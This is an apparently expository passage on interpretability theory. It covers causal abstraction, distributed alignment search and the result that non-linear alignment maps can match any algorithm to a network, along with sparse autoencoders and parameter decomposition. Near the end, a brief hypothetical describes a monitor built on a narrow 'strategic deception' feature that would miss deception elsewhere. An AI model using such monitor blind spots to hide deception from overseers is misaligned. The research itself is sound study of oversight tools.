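The unknowns in these theorems do not include the steps of the network's computation. The theorems describe the network only by its activations or by the function f it computes, and different algorithms can compute the same function. For example, one network might find an object's position by comparing the image with stored examples, and another by locating edges and solving for the centre. If the two produce the same activations on every input, each theorem gives the same latents for both.

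The supervised theorems establish a little more because they use the readout. They identify which part of the final activations affects the predicted labels and show that this part is linear in the latents. They do not cover how the earlier layers compute it.

The switch network shows that even a unique decomposition of activations can fail to describe how the network computes its output. If each hidden state may use only one of two directions, the dictionary found earlier, with directions (1, 0) and (2, 1), is unique up to order and scale, but only its first entry affects the output.

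## Theorems on whether a network's internal variables are unique

To establish which variables a network uses, researchers need a definition of when a network and an algorithm behave alike under intervention. They usually treat both as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a function that computes its value from other variables. The neurons of a network form such a model, as do the variables of a short program. An intervention replaces some of the model's functions with constants.

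*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) traces this problem to philosophical debates that began long before interpretability research, about what it takes for a physical system, such as a brain, to carry out a computation. An early proposal, from Hilary Putnam among others, required only a mapping from the system's states to the computation's states under which the transitions match. Critics replied with "triviality arguments" that if any mapping is allowed, almost any system carries out almost any computation. David Chalmers responded by requiring the system to divide into parts whose causal relations match those of the computation. Both the triviality problem and Chalmers's remedy have close counterparts in the theory of neural networks.

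### Matching interventions

Let N be the network's causal model and A the algorithm. Causal abstraction uses two maps. The map τ turns a complete state of the network into a complete state of the algorithm, and ω turns interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. A is an abstraction of N if

τ(state of N after intervention i) = state of A after intervention ω(i)

for every permitted i. Researchers can intervene on the network and translate the result, or translate the intervention and run the algorithm, and they reach the same state either way. The map τ must also be able to produce every state of the algorithm.

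So far, τ can compute one variable of the algorithm from activations scattered across the whole network. Constructive abstraction rules this out by dividing the neurons into non-overlapping groups, one for each variable, possibly with some neurons left over. Each variable must be a function of its own group, and interventions set whole groups.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a circuit on four binary inputs. B1 is 1 if the first two inputs are equal, B2 is 1 if the last two are equal, and the output is 1 if B1 and B2 agree. In their network for this task, two of the first-layer neurons are

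ReLU(x1 − x2) and ReLU(x2 − x1)

Both neurons are zero when x1 = x2, and exactly one of them is 1 otherwise. Together they determine B1, which is 1 when they have the same value, but neither does so alone, because the first is zero for the inputs 01 as well as for 00 and 11. The network therefore has a group of neurons for B1, and a similar pair for B2.

An invertible change of variables can also relate two causal models, and it can turn a variable with no effect into a cause. Suppose a different circuit computes D1, which is 1 if the first two inputs are equal, and D2, the final answer, directly from all four inputs. The output copies D2, so D1 has no effect on it. Now set B1 = D1, and let B2 be 1 if D1 and D2 agree. This change is invertible because B1 and B2 determine D1 and D2. In the new variables, the circuit is the one above, in which B1 does affect the output. Changing B1 while holding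 B2 fixed requires changing both D1 and D2, and the output copies D2. B1 is therefore a cause of the output even though it equals D1, because intervening on B1 is different from intervening on D1 alone.

### Searching for an alignment

In trained networks, information about one variable often spreads over many neurons. Sutter and colleagues therefore define a distributed abstraction, which applies an invertible alignment map to each layer's activations and then requires a constructive abstraction in the new coordinates. If M is the alignment map, an interchange intervention on one block of coordinates produces the activations

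a′ = M⁻¹(M(a_base), with the chosen block taken from M(a_source))

and the network runs on from a′.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds M by training. Researchers choose an algorithm, a layer, and the number of coordinates for each of the algorithm's variables. They then perform interchange interventions on many pairs of inputs and treat the algorithm's prediction y as the correct answer for each. Gradient descent adjusts M, while the network's weights stay as they are, to minimise

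−Σ log p(y | base input, interchange)

where p is the probability that the network gives to y after the interchange. The score is the IIA on pairs held out from training. Researchers usually take a high score as sufficient evidence that the algorithm is an abstraction of the network.

The original version of DAS uses rotations, and most later work also restricts M to linear maps, but the definition of distributed abstraction allows any invertible M. The question is what the test can still establish without the linear restriction.

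### Any algorithm for any network that solves the task

Sutter and colleagues' main theorem is that, for any algorithm for a task and any network that satisfies five assumptions, there is an alignment map under which the algorithm passes every interchange test. These tests are the interventions that researchers perform in practice, and they use values that some input produces, possibly after interchanges in earlier layers.

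| Assumption | Requirement | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Countable inputs | The possible inputs form a list, even if it is endless | Inputs that are arbitrary real numbers |
| No loss of input information | Different inputs give different activations at every layer | ReLU or a narrow layer can merge inputs |
| Every output reachable | From each layer, some activations make any given output the clear winner | A final layer with too few dimensions for its vocabulary |
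| Compatible ordering | The layers have room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one spare neuron per layer | A network that is too shallow or too narrow |
| Task solved | The top-ranked output is correct on every input | Untrained or weak networks |

These conditions are mild for language models. Text strings and digital images each form a countable set. Sutter and colleagues also prove that a transformer with random weights drawn from a continuous distribution represents every input differently with probability 1, if its arithmetic is exact. The assumption about outputs is less certain, but they cite evidence that language models can still produce nearly all their words.

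The switch network fails the second assumption because the inputs 01 and 10 produce the same hidden state. Adding one neuron fixes this, and the enlarged network is small enough to show how the proof works.

### A perfect alignment by construction

If the extra neuron is h3 = ReLU(x1) and has zero weight in the output, y is still h1 − 2h2 and still counts as on above 0.5. The inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11 now give four different hidden states: (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (2, 1, 1).

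One algorithm stores the first switch in a variable v and outputs v XOR x2. Neuron h3 holds the first switch, but changing h3 does not affect the network's output. If v corresponds to h3, an interchange leaves the base input's answer unchanged, which agrees with the algorithm only when both inputs have the same first switch. This happens in 8 of the 16 pairs, so the IIA is 50%.

Now number the inputs from 1 to 4 and let M send the hidden state of input n to the point (n, n, n). Each coordinate alone then identifies the input. Assign the first coordinate to v, with v = 0 for inputs 1 and 2 and v = 1 for inputs 3 and 4.

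If the base is 00 and the source is 11, the interchange produces (4, 1, 1). No input gives this point, so the construction has not yet fixed where M⁻¹ sends it. With v = 1 and x2 = 0, the algorithm predicts that the output is on. Let M⁻¹ send the point to an unused hidden state that turns the output on, such as (5, 0, 0), where y = 5. If the base is 01 and the source is 11, the point is (4, 2, 2) and the algorithm predicts off, so M⁻¹ can send it to (0, 5, 0), where y = −10. The same step works for all twelve pairs of different inputs, provided that each pair gets its own hidden state. In the other four pairs, the base and the source are the same input, so the interchange changes nothing and the network's output is already correct, which makes the IIA 100%.

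This success is no evidence of how the network uses the first switch. The inverse map M⁻¹ works as a lookup table that contains the algorithm's answer for every pair of inputs, and building it requires knowing both the algorithm and the network beforehand. Changing only the table would give the same success for a different algorithm.

The general proof has the same structure. Countably many inputs give countably many interchanges, but uncountably many activations produce any given output, because a small enough change to the activations does not change the top-ranked output. An unused activation is therefore always available. For algorithms that span several layers, the proof goes layer by layer. In each layer, at least one coordinate stays free of interventions and records the values that the algorithm's earlier variables should have. Since no layer maps different activations to the same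 value, this record reaches the next layer, where the construction can be repeated.

A linear alignment map could not have achieved this for the three-neuron network. Because y is linear in the hidden state, a linear interchange changes y by g(source) − g(base), where g is a linear function that depends on the map. With base 00, the algorithm predicts off for source 01 and on for source 10, so g must be larger for 10 than for 01. With base 01, it predicts on for source 01 and off for source 10, so g must be smaller for 10 than for 01. No linear map can satisfy both conditions, however many coordinates are assigned to v, so the algorithm fails the test when only linear maps are allowed.

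### Alignments with untrained networks

The theorem establishes that a perfect alignment map exists, but researchers still have to find it. Sutter and colleagues tested whether they could, using three families of maps. The identity map leaves the neurons as they are, and a greedy search chooses which neurons belong to each variable. The linear maps are orthogonal matrices. The non-linear maps are reversible neural networks, whose size controls how complex the map can be.

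The paper's main task was hierarchical equality, a continuous version of the four-input circuit. The input is four vectors of four numbers each, paired as the first two and the last two, and the answer is true if the vectors are equal in both pairs or in neither. A network with three hidden layers of 16 neurons solved it with more than 99% accuracy. For an algorithm that computes both equalities and then compares them, linear maps gave a much lower IIA in the third layer than in earlier ones. Someone who relied on linear maps might conclude that the third layer no longer represents the two equalities separately. With non-linear maps, the IIA was close to perfect in every layer.

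They then applied the method to untrained networks with random weights. The most complex map still reached an IIA above 80% in the first layer. Simpler maps scored lower before training and improved as the network trained.

Sutter and colleagues failed to match one algorithm to the network. This algorithm copies the first vector into a variable and computes the answer from that variable and the rest of the input. Its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) stayed near 50% with every kind of map, although further tests suggested that the network's activations preserve the first vector. Sutter and colleagues suspect that the reversible network they used to learn the map was too small.

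The second task was indirect object identification. For example, the correct next word after "Ann and Ben found a key. Ben gave it to" is "Ann". The algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named, and the algorithm outputs the other person's name. If an interchange changes this variable from "second" to "first" in the example, the algorithm outputs "Ben".

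Sutter and colleagues used language models from the Pythia family with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Only the two larger models learned the task. With non-linear maps, the algorithm still aligned with all four, near perfectly when they were randomly initialised. Full training lowered the scores of the two smallest models. In the largest, performance on the task began to improve at around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer alignment map scored close to 100% throughout training. Maps with one or two layers reached that level only later, and linear maps approached it only in the fully trained model.

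The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, so it does not cover networks that fail. Their high scores are still possible because an interchange between two different inputs can create activations that neither input produces. A flexible M⁻¹ can map these to whatever activations give the desired answer, even if the network answers ordinary inputs incorrectly. A perfect IIA can therefore come from what the alignment map has learned about the task.

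### Generalisation as a further test

Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that the map in the proof is an extreme case of overfitting. Its existence does not imply that it can be learned from limited data. For example, it could not be learned for the algorithm that copies the first vector.

Testing on held-out data only partly solves the problem. The near-perfect scores on untrained Pythia models came from test sentences that DAS had not seen in training, so the maps had not just memorised pairs of sentences. But the IIA on the test set was low when the training and test sentences had no names in common. A variable for the order of two people should not depend on who they are, so this second test comes closer to the claim researchers want to make. Geiger and colleagues also argue that generalisation and prediction are the best setting for studying what a system computes.

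Testing on unseen inputs can expose a lookup table, but it can still leave more than one account. The original switch network has only four inputs, and the 16 pairs cover all of them, so no unseen input remains on which an account could fail. The account with separate OR and AND variables and the account with a joint count both pass every test if the output is read only as on or off.

### What linear maps assume

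Sutter and colleagues accept that linear maps avoid the trivial result, and they advise using them when there is reason to believe that the network encodes the relevant variables linearly. Restricting the maps in this way therefore relies on an assumption about the network that the same experiment cannot justify. In Pythia, the linear maps' scores followed the model's performance on the task much more closely than the non-linear maps' scores did. Sutter and colleagues are tempted to read this as support for linear encoding, but write that they cannot formalize the intuition. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, which suggests that even linear maps can learn part of the task.

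Work on probes ran into the same difficulty. A complex probe may learn the property on its own, and a simple one may miss information that the network uses. Researchers tried measuring how much a probe could memorise, plotting its accuracy against its complexity, and preferring the probe with the shortest description. None of these methods led to agreement on how complex a probe should be.

Some evidence points to structure that a single direction cannot capture. Sutter and colleagues cite studies in which language models represent the days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix. These are weaker counterexamples to the linear hypothesis than they may seem, because a circle lies in a plane and a linear map can assign that whole plane to one variable. As Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn formulate it, the hypothesis is about how features add and scale, and it allows features with several dimensions.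 In 2024, Róbert Csordás and colleagues found that recurrent networks can store sequences in a fundamentally non-linear form, which is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis.

Linear maps can also find variables that the network does not use. Suppose neuron p carries a feature but does not affect the output, while neuron q affects the output but is zero on both the base and source inputs. Let p be 0 on the base and 1 on the source. A rotation gives the coordinates (p + q)/√2 and (p − q)/√2. If an experimenter replaces only the base's first coordinate with the source's and rotates back, both p and q become 1/2. The output now depends on the feature in p, although neither input activated q. In 2024 Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues called effects of this kind interpretability illusions. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that the illusions may be artefacts of particular ways of evaluating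 the method, and that they depend on how one defines a cause.

*Parasite Features* (2026) gives theoretical conditions under which linear maps link causally unrelated features to imitate the hypothesised variable. In one of its tasks, an alignment map made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural. Rotations alone failed to recover meaningful variables in the harder tasks, but adding another linear map to the rotation made spurious pathways more likely. The trade-off between flexibility and identifiability therefore exists even among linear maps. A score from a linear map is better evidence than one from an unrestricted map, but researchers still have to check which pathway produced it.

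### Changes of coordinates that keep an abstraction

So far, different choices of coordinates have led to rival accounts, but some changes of coordinates are harmless. The harmless changes matter for the world question because recovery theorems always leave some freedom in how to write the latents.

This freedom often extends to whole blocks of latents. *On the Identifiability of Causal Abstractions* (Li, Kaba and Ravanbakhsh, 2025) considers an observer who sees pairs of inputs from before and after a random, unknown intervention. An earlier theorem shows that if every latent is sometimes the only target, the observer can recover each latent up to an invertible function. The paper shows that if interventions hit groups of latents instead, the observer can still recover a coarser version of the causal model, and it calculates how coarse from the groups. In the kind of block-level recovery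 relevant here, the observer learns which information belongs to each block, but not which coordinates to use within it. For example, one representation might describe an object's position by horizontal and vertical distance, and another by angle and radius.

Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, ask whether accounts built on such blocks survive this freedom. They start from a representation whose coordinates fall into fixed blocks, and a constructive abstraction in which each block determines one concept, meaning one variable of the high-level model. Interventions set complete blocks. Their theorem concerns an invertible change of coordinates S. It preserves every constructive abstraction on those blocks if and only if S consists of

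- an invertible change within each block, and then
- a reordering of the coordinates, with each concept still assigned to the coordinates of its original block.

One direction of the proof is straightforward. We can read a concept from the new coordinates by undoing the reordering and the change within its block, then applying the old function. An intervention that set the old block to fixed values also sets the new block to fixed values.

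For the converse, Zaghw and colleagues use the most detailed abstraction, in which each concept is the entire content of its block. If S preserves this abstraction, each old block is a function of one new block. Since S is invertible, these functions are invertible too, so S does not mix the blocks.

Their counterexample has two binary coordinates, c1 and c2, each a block and a concept of its own. Let the new coordinates be

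d1 = c1 XOR c2, d2 = c2

The first concept, c1, is now d1 XOR d2, and the second, c2, is d2. Both depend on d2, so the new coordinates cannot be divided into separate groups that each determine one concept. Setting c1 to 0 gives d1 = 0 XOR c2 = d2, so the old intervention now copies d2 into d1 instead of setting a coordinate to a constant.

The same recoding produced the rival pair of factors for the two switches, so when the switches are fair, the ambiguity in the world question includes a change that destroys constructive abstractions. The reorderings and flips that remain when the switches are biased and independent belong to the harmless class.

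A change outside the class has to break at least one abstraction, but it may leave others largely intact. Zaghw and colleagues give an example with the blocks {c1, c2} and {c3, c4} and the concepts c1 XOR c2 and c3 XOR c4. The new coordinates are

c1 XOR c3, c2 XOR c3, c3, c4

This mixes the blocks, but the first concept is still the XOR of the first two coordinates, because c3 enters twice and cancels. They count the abstraction as preserved. But it is preserved in a looser sense than in the theorem, because setting c1 and c2 to 0 now means setting the first two coordinates to the current value of c3, which is not a constant.

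An alignment map usually does more than change coordinates in this harmless sense. A rotation that mixes neurons from different groups lies outside the class for those groups. If such a rotation gives a high IIA, the researcher has found a new division of the activations into variables, and evidence about the old division does not automatically apply to the new one.

### Moving an intervention between autoencoders

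Zaghw and colleagues illustrate the harmless changes with a synthetic experiment. They drew four independent factors, z1, n1, z2 and n2, uniformly between −1 and 1. They passed z1 and n1 through one non-linear function and z2 and n2 through another, then added the outputs to get an observation of ten numbers. The high-level model contains z1 and z2 but omits the nuisance factors n1 and n2.

The networks were autoencoders with a code of four numbers split into two blocks. Each block had its own decoder, and the reconstruction was the sum of the two decoders' outputs. Zaghw and colleagues trained one reference autoencoder and ten others with different random seeds. They kept only autoencoders whose squared reconstruction error was at most 1% of the data's variance. The reference and four of the ten others met this threshold, and the remaining six had errors of about 10%.

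To set z1 to a new value in the reference model, they first used labelled examples to find the block that predicts z1. Because the concept omits n1, many settings of that block correspond to the same value of z1, so they chose the one closest to the current setting. They then translated the edited block into each of the other autoencoders, using maps fitted to the codes of shared observations, and decoded the results. The correct result was the observation with only z1 changed.

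Across 5,000 interventions on each concept, the error was about 0.0074 in the reference model and between 0.0093 and 0.0119 in the other four. Without intervention, the same autoencoders had reconstruction errors of 0.0073 to 0.0079, so moving the edit between models added little error. This supports the theorem's practical reading in a favourable case, where the architecture matched the process that generated the data, labels identified the blocks, and only autoencoders that had learned to reconstruct well were included. Zaghw and colleagues do not claim that the learned models form an exact abstraction.

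### From recovered blocks to the network's variables

The theorem connects the two identifiability questions. Suppose a recovery theorem identifies the latents in blocks, up to the order of the blocks and an invertible change within each. Any two representations it permits then differ by a harmless change of coordinates. If a constructive abstraction that assigns one concept to each block holds in one representation, it also holds in the other, once researchers carry over the assignment of concepts to blocks and translate the interventions. They therefore do not need to know the "right" coordinates within a block to give a stable account of what setting the block does.

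This argument assumes that an abstraction is already given. The theorem does not establish that one exists for the recovered blocks, or that it is unique. Zaghw and colleagues also distinguish the generating factors from the concepts in their notation and do not assume that they coincide. In their experiment, the high-level model keeps only two of the four generating factors, z1 and z2. A concept can also be a coarser quantity computed from its block. For instance, a block might hold an object's position while the network uses only the object's distance from the centre of the image.

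The network may also use variables that depend on more than one block. When an observer can recover the two biased switches, each switch is a block. But in one exact account, the hidden layer's variables are OR and AND, which each depend on both switches. A constructive abstraction on the blocks {z1} and {z2} therefore cannot have OR or AND as a concept, even though the observer has recovered every factor that generated the data.

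## What knowing every weight does and does not settle

Recovery theorems treat the mixing function as unknown. Researchers who study a trained network usually have white-box access, so they know every weight and can read and set every activation. Whether they also know the mixing function, and can therefore do without the theorems, depends on which function plays that role. If it maps world factors to activations, the weights give only its last part, from the network's input to the activations. If it is the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder, the network's weights do not contain it. The weights give the complete mixing function only when the network generates data from its own latents.

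### From the world to the activations

Suppose a network classifies photographs, and the world latents z are the objects in the scene, their positions and the lighting. The function g maps these latents to a photograph, and the network's function f maps the photograph to activations, so a = f(g(z)). The weights specify f, but g depends on the physics of light and the camera, which are outside the network. Zaghw and colleagues write the whole process from latents to activations as one map, and a researcher with the weights knows only the f part of it.

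If different inputs always give different activations, the researcher can compute the input x from the activations a as well as a from x. A candidate world is a distribution of latents z and a process that turns them into inputs. Any candidate that gives the right distribution of inputs also gives the right distribution of activations, because f maps inputs to activations. The converse holds because the researcher can invert f. The same candidates therefore fit both kinds of data, so recovering z from activations is as hard in principle as recovering it from inputs.

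When f merges some inputs, the activations can hold less about the world. For latents with finitely many values, the mutual information I(z; x) is the average number of bits by which seeing x reduces uncertainty about z. Since x determines a, an observer who has x learns nothing further from a, so

I(z; x) = I(z; x, a) = I(z; a) + I(z; x | a)

The last term is what x adds for someone who already has a. It cannot be negative, and therefore

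I(z; a) ≤ I(z; x)

This is the data processing inequality of information theory. In the switch network with fair, independent switches, the inputs carry 2 bits about the pair of switches. The hidden layer carries only 1.5 bits, because it encodes only how many switches are on. When exactly one switch is on, which happens half the time, the hidden layer loses the one bit that identifies it, so the average loss is half a bit. Adding a third neuron that copies the first switch restores this information. The observer still can't tell the switches from the rival pair of factors, because the inputs were already ambiguous between them.

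A layer can still make a factor easier to read. The two inputs of the switch network determine XOR, but no linear probe can compute XOR from the inputs alone. A linear probe on the hidden layer can, because XOR is h1 − 2h2. Similarly, the pixels of a photograph may determine which animal it shows, even though a simple probe can decode the animal only from a late layer. Decoding from such a layer takes less data and computing power, which matters in practice because researchers have limited amounts of both, but it does not make the equivalence class any smaller.

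The bound applies to a fixed f, but f can itself be evidence about the world, because training may have used labels that the researcher doesn't have. Under the assumptions of Zhou and Klindt's theorem, training on labels makes some activations linear in the latents that affect those labels. A researcher with the network but not the labels can then learn something about z that unlabelled inputs would not reveal. The extra evidence therefore seems to come from the labels, through the weights, so knowing the weights of an untrained network would not provide it.

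### A generator's own inputs

A generator is a network that turns a list of numbers u, usually drawn at random, into data x = f(u), such as an image. Its latents are its inputs, so f is the whole mixing function. If f is invertible, anyone with the weights can compute u = f⁻¹(x). If several lists produce the same image, inverting f gives those lists but doesn't show which one was used.

These numbers are world latents if the generator made the image. For a photograph, inversion only gives the numbers from which this generator would produce the same picture, and a different generator can fit the photographs equally well. If u consists of two independent standard normal variables, the earlier rotation T gives such a generator, f(T⁻¹(w)). It produces the same images with the same frequencies, but inverting it gives different numbers. Both inversions are exact, and we could know every weight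 of both generators without knowing which of them, if either, resembles the process behind the photographs.

Joshi and colleagues describe the same freedom in autoencoders. If someone remixes the latent code and has the decoder undo the change, the reconstruction error stays the same. They conclude that labels such as "speech" for one latent and "music" for another aren't stable, because an equally good solution can blend the two.

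### The dictionary of a sparse autoencoder

In a sparse autoencoder (SAE), the dictionary D is the mixing function and the entries of the sparse code are the latents. *Methodological disaster zone*, a Stanford page on interpretability methods, describes each column of D as a candidate feature direction. The weights of the network under study determine its activations on every input, but they don't include D, which the researcher has to fit to a sample of those activations using a criterion they choose.

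For the switch network, the sparsity penalty selected the directions (1, 0) and (2, 1). The neurons' own directions also rebuild the hidden states exactly, but the total size of the entries then averages 1.25 over the four inputs, compared with about 1.06 for the selected directions. The direction (2, 1) doesn't appear among the network's weights.

The choice also depends on the data. If the two switches are never on together, the only hidden states are (0, 0) and (1, 0), so a single direction is enough and the dictionary has one entry fewer, although no weight has changed. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post from Apollo Research, reports that the features an SAE finds depend heavily on the dataset the SAE is trained on.

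### Several answers with nothing hidden

For world latents, an equivalence class reflects the observer's ignorance. Its members are rival accounts of something the observer hasn't seen, and at most one may be true. Someone who can't tell from the inputs whether z1 or z1 XOR z2 is a real switch could find out by looking at the switches.

A researcher who knows every weight can compute every activation on any input, before or after any intervention, so no part of the network is hidden. Two accounts of its internal variables that meet a criterion equally well may both agree with everything there is to inspect. In that case, there is no unique answer because the criterion for a good description has several optima. This is an inference from the definitions, not a published theorem.

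Similarly, the number 12 can be factored as 3 × 4 or 2 × 6, and studying 12 more closely will not reveal which is the real factorisation. Requiring the factors to be prime makes the answer unique (2 × 2 × 3, up to order) without adding any information about 12.

Similarly, a uniqueness theorem applied to activations shows that researchers who use the same criterion and have enough data will arrive at the same description, except for differences the theorem allows.

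Researchers who know every weight of a language model still can't run it on every possible text, so they may not know which of two descriptions scores better. More computing can reduce this uncertainty, because the weights already determine the answer.

Researchers disagree about whether there is a single right criterion. The Apollo post holds that a model "surely has some ground truth set of features it uses", whatever data researchers study it with. Joshi and colleagues lean the other way, treating latent variables as convenient coordinates for a recovered structure, just as Cartesian and polar coordinates describe the same geometry. If the Apollo view is correct, several optima suggest that the criterion is a poor substitute for the right one. Finding a better criterion would still require an argument about what makes a description good, which more measurements of the same network would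 not supply.

### Rotating a layer

A linear layer shows how a tie arises. Suppose it copies its two inputs, h1 = x1 and h2 = x2, without a ReLU, and the next weights compute

y = 2h1 + h2

Now rotate the activations:

k1 = 0.8h1 − 0.6h2

k2 = 0.6h1 + 0.8h2

The next weights can undo the rotation, because

k1 + 2k2 = (0.8h1 − 0.6h2) + (1.2h1 + 1.6h2) = 2h1 + h2 = y

Someone could build a second network with k1 and k2 as its neurons. It would give the same output on every input, but its weights would be different, so a researcher with white-box access could tell which network they had.

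If k1 and k2 are only new coordinates for the first network, there is no second set of weights to find. Interventions don't distinguish the two descriptions either. To raise k1 by 1 while holding k2 fixed, an experimenter adds 0.8 to h1 and subtracts 0.6 from h2. Both equations predict that y rises by 1, since the equation in h gives 2 × 0.8 − 0.6 = 1. Every intervention in one set of coordinates has an equivalent in the other. Both descriptions are right, even though h1 has twice the effect of h2 and k1 has half the effect of k2.

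An additional criterion can settle which variables to use, but reasonable criteria give different answers, even when they refer only to the weights. A researcher who wants each variable to depend on only one input will choose h1 and h2. A researcher who wants as few variables as possible to affect the output will choose the single coordinate (2h1 + h2)/√5, because the perpendicular coordinate has no effect on y.

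A ReLU after the layer removes much of this freedom. For h = (0, 1), the rotated activations are (−0.6, 0.8). A ReLU would set the first to zero, and the next weights could not restore the lost value. The coordinates in which the ReLU acts are therefore special to the network's arithmetic, but they need not be the best variables for an explanation. The hidden neurons of the switch network have ReLUs, and OR still matched the exact outputs only as the combination h1 − h2.

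### Rerunning the network with one value changed

Joshi and colleagues use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder, which separates associations, interventions and counterfactuals. A counterfactual is about one case that has already occurred. For instance, given that this prompt produced this output, what would the output have been if a certain activation had been different? In their abstract, they call counterfactual claims "largely unverifiable without controlled supervision".

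This is puzzling for a deterministic network. On input 01, the switch network's hidden state is (1, 0) and its output is on. If h2 had been 1, y would have been 1 − 2 = −1, and the output would have been off. Anyone with the weights can check this by setting h2 to 1 and rerunning the network.

One might suppose that the claim concerns only high-level variables, but Joshi and colleagues also apply it to raw activations. An appendix considers a language model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". It asks what the model would have output if the activations at layer 5 had been those from "The Colosseum is in". Pearl's procedure for such questions has three steps:

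- infer the unobserved background conditions from what happened
- change the chosen variable
- compute the result with the background conditions held fixed

Ordinary activation patching copies activations from one run into another. According to the appendix, it carries out only the change step and lacks the structural model that the other steps need.

For a deterministic network, the weights are that structural model. The background condition is the prompt, which the researcher has, and the later layers compute the result, so nothing remains to infer. The statement in the abstract therefore appears to be wrong as a claim about raw activations. Joshi and colleagues themselves list as an open research question when patching in transformers coincides with a true counterfactual. For deterministic runs, it seems to do so whenever the counterfactual question specifies what else stays fixed.

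After a change at layer 5, the experimenter can let every later activation respond or hold some of them at their old values. Joshi and colleagues are right that a claim about necessity is incomplete unless it specifies this choice, but rerunning the network answers each version of the question. A language model outputs probabilities, from which software usually draws the next word. The weights and the prompt are enough to compute counterfactual probabilities, but working out which word would have been drawn also requires the random number used in the draw.

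The claim is more convincing for high-level variables. Suppose we ask what the switch network would have output on input 01 if AND had been true and OR had stayed true. If neuron 1 represents OR and neuron 2 represents AND, the hidden state becomes (1, 1) and y is −1. If OR is h1 − h2 and AND is h2, the hidden state becomes (2, 1) and y is 0. Each mapping from variables to activations gives an exact answer, but the question has no single numerical answer until someone specifies the mapping.

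Knowing every weight is not enough to answer counterfactual questions about the world. To find out what a network would have output if the river in a photograph had been higher, a researcher needs the photograph that would have resulted. The network can process that photograph, but its weights don't determine what the photograph would look like, because that depends on g and on the rest of the scene. Controlled supervision, such as a second photograph taken after someone has raised the water level, provides evidence that white-box access doesn't.

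### Features of the data and features of the network

A thought experiment from the online debate about SAEs shows how a description of the activations can miss the network's own variables. In it, a network draws any animal a user names. Its first thirty layers turn the request into fifty numbers, such as furriness, size and tail length. The next thirty layers use only these numbers to draw the picture.

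A researcher then trains an SAE on the drawing layers, using many requests that each name one animal. The sparsest code may well have an entry for each kind: giraffe, elephant and, with a larger dictionary, fat giraffe. A person could name these entries, but no step in the drawing layers depends on "giraffe" as such. If the researcher sets the fifty numbers to values that suit a unicorn, the network draws a unicorn, even if the first thirty layers could never have produced those values. The researcher could predict this from an account based on the fifty numbers, but not from a list of known animals. The SAE has found something closer to a world latent, the animal in the request, than to an internal causal variable.

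Defenders of SAEs reply that language models perform many tasks but only a few on any given text, so sparsity still helps to separate the tasks even if all the features of one task are active together. A dictionary may also be too small to give each of a thousand animals its own entry, in which case it could use fewer entries by representing them with the fifty numbers. Whether the failure occurs would depend on the size of the dictionary and the mix of tasks in the data.

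The Apollo post generalises the worry by distinguishing features of the activations, which describe the activations concisely, from features of the model, which make the causal graph of the whole network as simple as possible. Methods that decompose one layer in isolation are likely to find features of the activations. In one of the post's examples, all the data lie on a complicated curve in the plane, but the network processes the two coordinates independently. A researcher who analysed only the activations could find the curve and wrongly conclude that the network uses it.

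Another example has four objects: a blue square, a red square, a blue circle and a red circle. Later layers read colour and shape separately. An SAE can represent each object with one active entry by learning the four combinations, or with two by learning colours and shapes. It will learn the combinations because they need fewer active entries. If k colours and k shapes were active at once, in every pairing, the combinations would need k² active entries and the separate features would need 2k. For k = 3, that is nine against six, so the SAE would learn the separate features instead. The dictionary would change because the data had changed, even if later layers read the activations as before.

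In a third example, ten ReLU neurons approximate the function x². Only one direction in their ten-dimensional space affects the output. The activations alone do not single it out, but the outgoing weights specify it directly. A reader who tried the example also recovered the direction from gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in each activation. The switch network has the same structure on a smaller scale, since its SAE entry along (2, 1) is active but has no effect.

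Critics of the post replied that researchers can check a feature by changing it and watching the output. This test would expose the entry along (2, 1). It is less useful for telling the network's own variable from a near copy, because changing the near copy also changes the output, and the researcher may not know exactly how the output should change. Others argued that "red square" is a useful level of description even if later layers read colour and shape separately. The post's defenders answered that the same argument would justify using the raw neurons, since they represent the activations perfectly, and that the whole task is to work out which combinations matter downstream. They also conceded that the post's argument is not conclusive, which is why its title includes the word "may".

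*Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?* proposes a test in which researchers receive five real SAE features and five invented ones, and must tell them apart from the weights and a single prompt, without the dataset. In one of the post's hypothetical examples, a language model is trained on text that excludes Wikipedia, and an SAE is trained on the model's activations for text that includes it. The SAE might find a feature for Wikipedia's citation style, although the model had no opportunity to learn one. In another, a feature that appears to represent strategic deception is really a cluster of cases in two strategy games, all produced by a broader feature for power dynamics. A monitor built on the narrower feature would miss deception elsewhere.

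One commenter on the Apollo post observed that someone could know everything about the weights of a classifier that separates A from B and still not know what A and B are. The same weights could be safe on one kind of data and dangerous on another. Researchers must still study the data to find out what an internal variable refers to.

### Taking the weights apart

Parameter decomposition splits the weights themselves into parts. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues set out the original criteria in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025). The parts should add up to the network's weights, each input should need as few of them as possible, and each part should be as simple as possible. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey judged that first method impractical because it needed a lot of computation and was sensitive to its settings, and they introduced one that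 needs less computation. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) extended the approach to small transformers. The latest version is in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), by Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues.

They write each weight matrix as

W = U1V1ᵀ + U2V2ᵀ + … + Δ

Each product is a subcomponent that reads one direction of the incoming activations, V, and writes to one direction of the outgoing activations, U. The remainder Δ makes the sum exact, and training keeps Δ small. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns.

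A second network estimates how important each subcomponent is at each position in a text, on a scale from 0 to 1. A subcomponent with importance 1 must stay at full strength, while one with importance 0 can be set to any strength from 0 to 1 and the language model's output should hardly change. Training penalises high importance so that few subcomponents count as necessary, and it adds an extra penalty for those that are often important.

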